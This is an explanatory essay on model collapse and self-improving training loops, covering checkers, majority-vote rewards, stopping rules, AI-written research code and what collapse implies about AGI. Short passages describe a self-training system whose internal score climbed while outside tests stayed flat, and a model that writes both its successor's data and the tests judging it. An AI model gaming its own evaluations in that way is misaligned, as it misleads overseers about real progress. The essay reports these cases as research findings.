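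This may seem to conflict with a theorem called the data-processing inequality, by which processing data can't add information about the outside world. However, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. What AlphaZero lacked was the computation to find it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a search. Suppose one of n boxes contains a coin. The row of boxes fixes the answer from the start, but someone who has opened b of them has learned, on average,

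log₂ n − ((n − b) / n) × log₂(n − b)

bits about where the coin is. With 1,024 boxes, opening half of them gives 5.5 of the 10 bits needed. More computation can therefore make a system more capable without any new data, as long as the answer follows from what it already has and it can recognise the answer when it finds it.

### A training round with a checker

A language model can train in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. In each round, the model attempts every problem several times, and the next version trains on the attempts that pass. Reinforcement learning also makes the failed attempts less likely.

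Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that a right answer passes the check, and ψ the chance that a wrong one does. The share of right answers in the new training set is

(1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ)

If the model is wrong 70% of the time and the checker passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 89% of the answers in the new training set are right. A successor that only imitates these answers could do much better than the model that wrote them.

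How much the successor improves also depends on how the model's right answers are spread across problems. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. If it has a 30% chance on every problem, eight attempts at each will produce at least one right answer to 94% of them, which gives the successor much to learn from. If it always solves the easiest 30% and never solves the rest, the checker passes only answers to problems the model had already mastered, so the successor has little to learn.

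### How accurate the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved how good a checker must be in a simple case with two possible answers to each question. With unlimited synthetic data, the successor becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers p is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. Below this limit, right answers outnumber wrong ones among those that pass. Above it, the successor learns the opposite of the truth.

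| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Highest error rate the loop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no checking) | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters, so a checker that rejects most right answers can still work if it rejects an even larger share of wrong ones, though it needs more attempts to choose from. The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data. In simulations with limited data and a weak checker, a successor trained on about 10,000 examples did better than one trained on more.

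The team also trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its first choice was within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was that close 60% of the time, but the model could not identify which one. When it had to pick the best of the 50 itself, its pick was within 1% only 19% of the time.

A successor trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, was worse than the first model. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The successor began to beat the first model once the checker let through no more than about 54% of wrong answers. Under the two-answer theorem, the checker would have had to be much stricter, since the first model was wrong about 80% of the time. A looser checker was probably enough because wrong numerical answers differ from one another, so the right answer can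 be the most common one without being a majority.

A more capable model isn't always a better checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, then compared several methods of choosing which ones to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but the ones it selected were about as useful for training as a random selection. Llama 2's own selection worked better, and the model trained on it beat the one that wrote the summaries. Llama 2 made this selection without an outside check, but new information still entered through the articles, many of which it hadn't trained on.

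### A slightly biased checker

A checker may also have a consistent bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated filtering draws the model toward the checker's own estimate. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

Suppose the true average height in a population is 170 cm, a researcher's model estimates it at 168, and her checker accepts only heights that seem plausible if the average is 171. The accepted heights average closer to 171 than the model's do, so the next model's estimate moves toward 171. If each round halves the remaining distance, the estimates are 168, 169.5, 170.25, 170.6 and 170.8. The error falls from 2 cm to 0.25 cm in two rounds, then grows toward 1 cm. A researcher who stopped after two rounds would report a large improvement and might wrongly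 expect it to continue.

Yi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with an image model trained on only 500 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, the checker kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. Without a checker, the images deteriorated badly. With the best checker, the model reached an error score of 21.2. With weaker checkers, it stopped improving early or got worse.

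The best checker was trained on 60,000 real images, and the loop passed some of that information on to the model. A model trained directly on those images scored 17.6, so the loop recovered much of the checker's information but did not go beyond it.

The amount of synthetic data per round may matter too. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports experiments on mathematical reasoning in which a reward model filtered the data. Scores rose and then fell when the amount stayed constant. When it grew each round, scores mostly kept rising, though very long training still caused some decline.

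### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model write programming problems and solve them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program. A Python interpreter runs the code to confirm that the problem is valid and to check the solution.

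The model also gets a reward for writing useful problems. The reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or zero if all or none succeed. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one solved in four out of eight earns 0.5, so training favours problems that the model can solve, but only rarely.

Versions of the model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues describe this as learning from zero data. That is true of this stage of training, but the models had already trained on a huge amount of human text, and Python supplied a reliable check.

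R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such check. One model writes questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The first model gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as the first "ungrounded" self-play method of this kind, and proposes steadying it with a small number of human examples.

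*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods for 15 rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model. It also tested a bare loop that checked answers against the correct ones but did not select problems or adjust rewards. The table gives scores on MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

| Loop | What judged the answers | Best score | Score after round 15 |
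|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | The true answers | 43.0% (round 4) | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 48.3% (round 9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | The model's majority vote | 48.7% (round 9) | 44.3% |

All three loops improved before they declined, so a short experiment can easily miss the decline. *MM-Zero* (2026), a similar method for models that handle images, raised a model's score on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and the model's average over several benchmarks was still rising in the fifth. Absolute Zero and R-Zero were probably still improving at that point.

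### Majority vote as a reward

A majority vote works as a check only where the model already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a question has two possible answers and the model votes nine times, the majority is right 73% of the time when each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time when that chance is 40%. Training on the vote rewards the model most for giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right, so the model becomes more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

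This can explain why training helps at first and harms later. Early on, the model learns to give its best answer more consistently. After that, voting no longer corrects its answers, but further training can still reinforce shared mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite another case, a 2025 study by Shafayat and colleagues in which reasoning models trained themselves and their gains stalled or reversed.

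Yet in the table, R-Zero declined less than either loop with an outside check. This shows that checking answers is not enough to keep a loop improving. A checker can confirm that 7 × 8 = 56 in every round, but the model learns nothing from practising a problem it already knows. The comparison doesn't show that voting is the better judge, because the methods also differ in how they choose problems and calculate rewards.

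*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improving systems learn from. Formal proof checkers rank first and a model's unaided opinion of its own work ranks last. The paper concludes that demonstrated improvements follow this ranking. That conclusion fits AlphaZero and the eigenvalue experiment but not the three loops above.

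### Measuring whether a round contains anything new

Wang and colleagues propose a way to detect when a loop is running out of things to learn. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure its loss on the same text and on the text from the next round. The difference is the learnable information gain:

gain = loss on the new round − loss on the previous round

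If the small model has a loss of 1.20 on the old text and 1.35 on the new text, the gain is 0.15. A gain near zero means the new text contains little that wasn't in the old text.

If the small model matches the previous round exactly, the gain equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. To see why both terms matter, suppose the loop outputs die rolls. One round produces all six numbers equally often, and the next produces only 1, 2 and 3, also equally often. The divergence is 0.69, but the entropy falls by 0.69 because the outputs are more predictable. The gain is therefore zero, which matches the fact that the second round produced nothing new.

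Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. They tested this rule on six methods, including the three in the table. The gain first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by it gave an average score of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best round of each run.

Ordinary validation, which stops when accuracy on a separate set of problems no longer improves, did slightly better at 47.0%. The new measure is therefore most useful where nobody has a set of problems with known answers. Its weakness is that it measures novelty rather than correctness, so a loop that began to produce nonsense would have a high gain. When the team switched a loop from mathematics to programming without retraining the small model, the warning came two rounds after the peak.

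The team also built a training method, ATRI, that combines the stopping rule with extra weight for unfamiliar examples. It averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for R-Zero and 46.5% for Absolute Zero. The stopping rule accounted for most of ATRI's advantage over the same loop without either feature. When the team added problems from public collections, the average rose to 55.7%, which suggests that the loop had run short of useful problems before the model reached its limit.

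### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly makes the model more likely to use reasoning that the original could already produce, which others call sharpening. Sharpening raises the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt but not the share it solves at least once in many attempts, so researchers test for it by comparing the two.

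In the bare loop, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 41.6% to 43.0% between rounds 2 and 4, and the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 73.8% to 75.4%. The second increase is a small sign of something more than sharpening, but it amounts to only 8 of 500 problems. By round 15, overtraining had cut the shares to 28.9% and 55.6%, and the model was finding about half as many different correct solutions per problem as at its peak.

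The argument that training creates new abilities is that a long solution can be practically impossible for the original model even if it can perform every step. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so someone who tested it a thousand times would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it solves the problem about 36% of the time. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since a network with random parameters could in principle produce any sequence of good moves by chance, but nobody would say that it could already play chess.

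The gains in mathematics from practising on code are harder to interpret. The model may have learned a general way of reasoning, or practice may have helped it use mathematics it already knew. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts a model can take and still count as having an ability. Even if training only sharpens existing abilities, it can greatly reduce inference compute. A model that solves in one attempt what used to take eight needs about an eighth of the compute, and nobody has to pick the right answer out of eight.

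### AI systems that help build AI systems

AI systems now write much of the software that developers use to train the next AI systems. This is also a loop, but one with many outside checks. Programs must run, new training methods must lower the loss on real text, and people decide whether to keep the results. In nearly all the work that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people review the outcome.

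They cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, but that choosing which research problems matter remained a bottleneck. The 80% figure measures who writes the code, not how fast research goes. Suppose programming takes half of a laboratory's research time and AI makes it ten times faster. The same research then takes 55% as long, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, research would only go twice as fast, unless AI also sped up the other half.

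Evidence that AI speeds up research is not enough to show that progress will accelerate, because that also depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement cuts the time needed for a given amount of research by 20%. If later improvements need no more research than the first, they take 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on, and any number of them would fit into five years. If each needs 30% more research than the last, each takes 1.04 times as long as the last (0.8 × 1.3), so progress slows slightly.

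Zenil and colleagues also argue that a system that improves at research in general will eventually need better tests as well as better answers, whereas the rules of chess stay the same however strong AlphaZero becomes. If a model writes both its successor's training data and the tests that judge the successor, the successor and the tests may come to agree without either becoming more accurate. People can prevent this by checking the tests against experiments or other evidence that the model did not produce, but this checking may become the slowest part of the work.

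## What collapse does and does not show about intelligence

Some people take model collapse as evidence that current AI is not on the way to AGI. Their argument goes:

1. A general intelligence can get better by building on its own thoughts.
2. Current models get worse when they train on their own outputs.
3. Therefore, current models are not on the way to general intelligence.

The conclusion also assumes that a model training on its own outputs is the machine equivalent of a person building on their own thoughts, and that developers can't simply add whatever the models lack.

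A person working through a problem on paper notices when two lines contradict each other and crosses one out, but a model in a closed loop trains on all its output, mistakes included. A model that reviews its own answer before giving it is a closer comparison. In their July 2026 survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. This finding supports the argument better than collapse does because it involves no training, but the study was published before the first reasoning models came out.

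The premise about general intelligence is also true only of some subjects, since reasoning alone can't supply new facts about the outside world. Chen and colleagues describe a position paper in which Schaul sets out three conditions for a closed system to master a skill. The system needs enough capacity, broad enough experience, and internal feedback that is informative and matches the goal. Pure mathematics can meet the feedback condition because a proof checker can run inside the system, but chemistry mostly can't because it needs experiments.

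The assumption that developers can't add what a model is missing also looks weak, because they already add proof checkers and program tests to language models. A model's failure without such a check is poor evidence of what it could do with one.

### How Zenil's claim changed

*Large Language Models As Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) is the best-known attempt to draw conclusions about AGI from collapse, and its conclusions are now much more cautious than in an early version. The early version predicted that self-training would lead to an "implosion" of diversity and knowledge instead of an intelligence explosion, and said that AGI "cannot be developed in a closed box". The September 2026 version is meant to correct "two formulations that are too strong".

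The first correction is to the early version's claim that a loop collapses if the share of real data shrinks toward zero. The reasoning was that real data pulls the model back toward the truth, so the model would drift at random as the share shrank and the pull disappeared. The current text replaces this claim with the grounding condition, which allows the share to shrink to zero as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

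The other correction concerns Zenil's preferred alternative, searching for short programs that could have produced the data. The early version used the data-processing inequality to argue that ordinary statistical training can't learn more about the world than its data contains. It ranked program-based methods above such training, which suggested that they could escape the limit. The current text says that they can't, because the inequality applies to every method. A program search may still find a pattern that another method misses in the same data, but this advantage would come from computation rather than extra information.

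The standard for outside checks also changed. The early version dismissed AlphaZero as a special case because a game's rules provide perfect verdicts, which are unavailable for open-ended problems. That standard was too strict, since Feng and colleagues had already shown that a loop can improve even with a checker that makes many mistakes. The current text requires only an evaluation that doesn't depend on the model, and says that evaluators can fail and need testing themselves.

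The claim that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator" is well supported. Learning to reproduce its own output gives a system no way to distinguish a better successor from a worse one. But this is a claim about a training procedure. Zenil and colleagues state that they derive no date or probability for AGI and that not every self-training system collapses.

They also no longer apply the argument to the leading models. They write in their abstract that models like Fable and Astra use symbolic computation and so are no longer purely statistical language models. They don't test this claim, and the companies don't disclose enough for anyone else to test it. If they are right, the argument from collapse doesn't cover the systems that people most often call steps toward AGI.

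### Why neither a fail nor a pass settles much

The copying result holds for any learner trained to imitate itself, no matter how capable it is, so a failure in a closed loop may be evidence only about the training rule.

Zenil and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows how much the source of evidence matters. A learner had to work out the short program behind a sequence of bits. In one condition, the closed loop, it learned from its own predictions. In the other two, an independent verifier supplied the evidence, either on randomly chosen questions or on questions chosen to distinguish between the remaining candidate programs.

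| Source of new evidence | Agreement with its own evidence | Accuracy on the true sequence | Exact program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 100% | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Verifier, random questions | 100% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Verifier, chosen questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing bits at random would give about 50%, so the closed loop achieved almost nothing. All three learners fit all the evidence they had accepted, so none could have measured its own progress without outside information. The task is tiny, and Zenil and colleagues say comparisons at matched compute are still to come.

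A short calculation shows how little a failure should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of model is on the way to AGI. She expects a closed loop to degrade 95% of the time if it is and 99% of the time if it isn't, because the training rule makes nearly everything degrade. After seeing it degrade, she should lower her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 29%

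If a researcher thinks a model has a 30% chance of being on the way to AGI, and it fails a collapse test that such models fail 30% of the time and others fail 90% of the time, her estimate should fall to 12.5%. The test would be less informative if models on the way to AGI failed it more often, and nobody has measured how often they would.

Avoiding collapse is also weak evidence of general intelligence. AlphaZero kept improving by training on games it played against itself, but what it learned about chess would not help it read a map. Avoiding collapse would be evidence of generality only if a system kept improving in many unrelated subjects, including some that its developers had not prepared it for.

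### Chains of people

The argument depends on the assumption that people would do better in a comparable loop. Psychologists have tested something close to this with transmission chains, in which each person learns from the previous person's output, as when children whisper a message around a circle.

In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith had people learn an invented language. It had a written word for each of 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. The first set of words was random. Each participant studied about half of the pictures with their words, then named all 27. Their answers became the language the next participant learned. Each chain had ten people, who didn't know they were part of one.

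The languages became easier to learn, but they also lost distinctions. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally ended up with the same name, whatever its shape or colour. This is collapse under the definitions that count lost diversity. Since the learners were people, collapse in a closed loop does not show that a learner lacks general intelligence.

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues changed only how they chose the next person's study set. If a participant had used the same word for several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures. Languages in these chains kept more distinctions and developed structure. In one chain, although nobody had designed a system or been asked to, the beginning of a word came to indicate colour, the middle shape and the end motion, so people could name pictures they had never seen.

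The filter is a kind of outside check, and it shows that such a check may need to contain little information. It removed ambiguous words but provided no information about which words were good. The people supplied the rest, including a preference for regular patterns and a lifetime of using a language that has them.

Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish explained in 2007 why such chains reveal the learners' preferences. Their ideal learners start with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible languages. Each learner updates the prior on the words it hears, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. In the long run, each language appears in the chain with its prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

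Suppose a language can be regular or irregular, and learners start out thinking there is an 80% chance that it is regular. A regular language produces a regular word 90% of the time, and an irregular one does so half the time. Each learner hears one word from the previous speaker. If the first language is irregular, the first learner has a 66% chance of settling on a regular one. That chance rises to 78% for the second learner and about 80% for the third, by which point the first language has almost no influence.

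A closed chain of such learners therefore reveals what they were inclined to believe beforehand. The change can look like decay if the first language was rich and the learners prefer simple ones, or like progress if the first language was disorganized. Neither outcome measures how well they learn. A language model trained only to fit its data has no explicit prior, but its design and earlier training also make some outputs more likely than others.

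### Finches that recover a song they never heard

A young male zebra finch normally learns to sing by copying an adult. If he grows up without hearing one, he develops an abnormal song, with irregular rhythms and drawn-out notes. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues reported an experiment in which such birds tutored young males, who then tutored others in turn. The pupils copied their tutors, but not exactly, and their small changes brought the song closer to normal. After three or four generations, the birds sang much like wild finches, though none of them had ever heard a wild song.

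This chain improves without outside examples or a judge, which most language models don't do, yet nobody would call it evidence that zebra finches are close to general intelligence. The information needed to improve the song was probably in the birds from the start, because evolution had given them a preference for certain sounds and rhythms, and each generation moved the song a little closer to that preference.

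The same could happen with a machine. A developer could build a model with a strong bias toward correct arithmetic, start it with bad examples and watch it recover over several rounds. Someone who saw only the rising score might conclude that the model was discovering arithmetic, when the developer had built most of it in. By Chollet's measure, the improvement would come from priors.

### Do people collapse too?

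Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the outputs of language models have silently collapsed. He explained that a model's reflection on a book chapter looks reasonable, but ten reflections on the same chapter are nearly identical, so training on more and more of them eventually makes the model worse. By contrast, he said, people's thoughts are noisier and more varied.

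He said that people collapse too, only more slowly. Children say surprising things because they haven't yet settled into habits, while adults return to the same thoughts and learn less from new ones. Other people help by bringing ideas that a person would not have had alone.

These are impressions rather than measurements, and Karpathy presented them that way. But if people's thinking also narrows in isolation, the useful comparison is how much faster models narrow under the same conditions.

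### Language models talking to each other

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied narrowing without retraining. Three copies of a model talked to each other for 1,000 rounds, with no set topic or goal. The copies could look up earlier parts of the conversation but nothing else. The study ran this experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

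To measure change, the team grouped the rounds in tens and used another model to convert each group's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The cosine distance between two lists is close to zero when the texts mean similar things and grows as their meanings diverge. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.192 away from the first ten. The models kept using new words while discussing much the same things.

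The team compared conversations between models with human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length. The human discussions moved 0.140 further from where they began. Their Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different meanings in a text, scaled by its length, was also 0.313 higher.

None of the 13 interventions reliably helped, including mixing models from different companies, changing the prompts, varying the number of speakers and introducing outside ideas every 30 rounds. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, 36 times as large, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, probably because text that random is mostly nonsense and varies little in meaning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded variety made separate runs differ more, but only because each run got stuck repeating its own kind of nonsense.

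These results are better evidence about the models than a self-training loop would be. The models' parameters never changed, so the copying result can't explain the results. A single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, so speakers agreeing too readily with each other can't fully explain them either.

But "collapse" may be the wrong word for much of this narrowness, because the models' conversations seem to have been narrow from the start and to have become only slightly narrower. The Vendi score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of a conversation, about a fifteenth of the gap between models and people. That ratio is rough because the two figures come from separate comparisons.

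The Reddit users also had an advantage over the models, which had only their training and one another to draw on. Reddit users read the news, go to work and remember their own lives, and new ones can join a discussion at any time. A closer comparison would put three people in a room for a week with no phones and no topic. Variety also isn't the same as capability. Three mathematicians who spent that week working on one proof would score badly on both measures but might finish the proof.

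### What a fair test would hold constant

To be informative about the learner, a test would have to give every learner the same outside information, compute and training rule, and include people as a baseline.

**Outside information** is the hardest of these to count. For text, one can use the model's loss on the text before training, which measures how much of it the model couldn't predict. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is 2.0 / ln 2, or about 2.9 bits per token. A checker's pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. If 10% of answers pass, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, so ten thousand verdicts contain about 4,700 bits, as much as about 1,600 tokens of new text.

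Those verdicts could still be far more useful than two or three pages of text, because each one is about the skill in question, while most of the bits in a text concern its wording. Bits are also a poor measure of what a proof checker provides, because its verdicts follow from rules the learner may already have. The checker saves the learner computation rather than providing information about the world. A tester should therefore report the number of verdicts and the checker's compute as well as the bits.

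The checker must also be independent of the learner. Using one language model to judge another may not be enough, because related models can share mistakes. Zenil and colleagues measured how 26 language models departed from ideal predictions on simple sequences. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different families. The team chose this analysis after seeing an earlier result, so it is tentative. Still, even the lower figure suggests that a judge from another company could share some of the learner's errors.

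The final score should come from a test that the loop never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model with no person involved. Partway through, its internal score reached new highs, which would have looked like progress if its score on an outside test had not stayed flat. The system detected this mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.

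Compute should include all the computation the learner uses for writing answers, checking them and training. Otherwise a learner that tries a million answers for each verdict would seem to learn more from the verdict than one that tries ten.

All the learners in a comparison should follow the same training rule. If one learner trains on all its output and another trains only on output that passes a check, the result mostly reflects the difference between the rules. Running each learner under both rules would separate the effect of the rule from that of the learner. A failure would then count against a learner only if another learner succeeded with the same rule, information and compute.

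People should get the same tasks and the same number of verdicts as the models, and likewise have no internet access. They could work alone or in a chain, leaving notes for the next person. People would start with years of schooling and the models with training on trillions of tokens, so the tasks should be unfamiliar to both, such as invented games. Where possible, both groups should start from equal scores. Compute can't be matched exactly because estimates of the brain's computing power are so uncertain, but the tester can at least report time and cost.

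Zenil and colleagues also suggest a way to test generality. The learner would face a series of environments that look different but share some underlying rules. A learner that had found the rules should need less outside information with each new environment, while one that only copies surface patterns would have to start again each time.

### The missing exchange rate

Such a test would measure the capability gained per unit of outside information. As with compute, it is safer to fix the improvement and count the information needed to reach it than to divide points gained by bits. In a hypothetical case, two models and a typical person each start at 40 on a test of an invented game and must reach 70. The first model needs 50,000 verdicts, the second needs 5,000, and the person needs 200. The second model gets ten times as much from each verdict as the first, but only a 25th as much as the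 person.

Parts of this have been tried on a very small scale. In the experiment with the verifier, Zenil and colleagues found that well-chosen questions cut the average number of rounds needed to find the right program from 7.25 to 5.04. If every round supplied the same amount of evidence, the learner needed about 30% less evidence.

Another version of the experiment held the outside information fixed by giving several methods the same 16 observations from each of 48 short programs. Each method had to predict what came next. A transformer got 54.4% right, while a method that listed every candidate program consistent with the observations and averaged their predictions got 74.8%. Because the information was identical, the difference came from what each method did with it, though part of it may come from using more compute, which the experiment did not match across methods. Giving all the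 candidate programs equal weight produced the best predictions, which is some evidence against the theory that shorter programs should get more weight.

Nobody has done this for large language models. Chen and colleagues list "the exchange rate of grounding" first among the open problems in their survey, but they define it as the smallest rate of outside information that keeps a system improving. That is narrower than how much capability each unit of information adds, since a system might need far more information to get much better than to avoid getting worse. The survey still relies on the early version of Zenil's paper for the claim that the outside signal must never fade, so the theoretical minimum may be lower than the survey implies.

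A system may not have a single rate across all subjects. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player with no outside information except the rules, which fit on a page. A system could not work out which drugs cure a disease from a page of rules, however much it computed. Because a system with a high rate in mathematics could have a low one in medicine, a tester would have to measure the rate separately for each subject.
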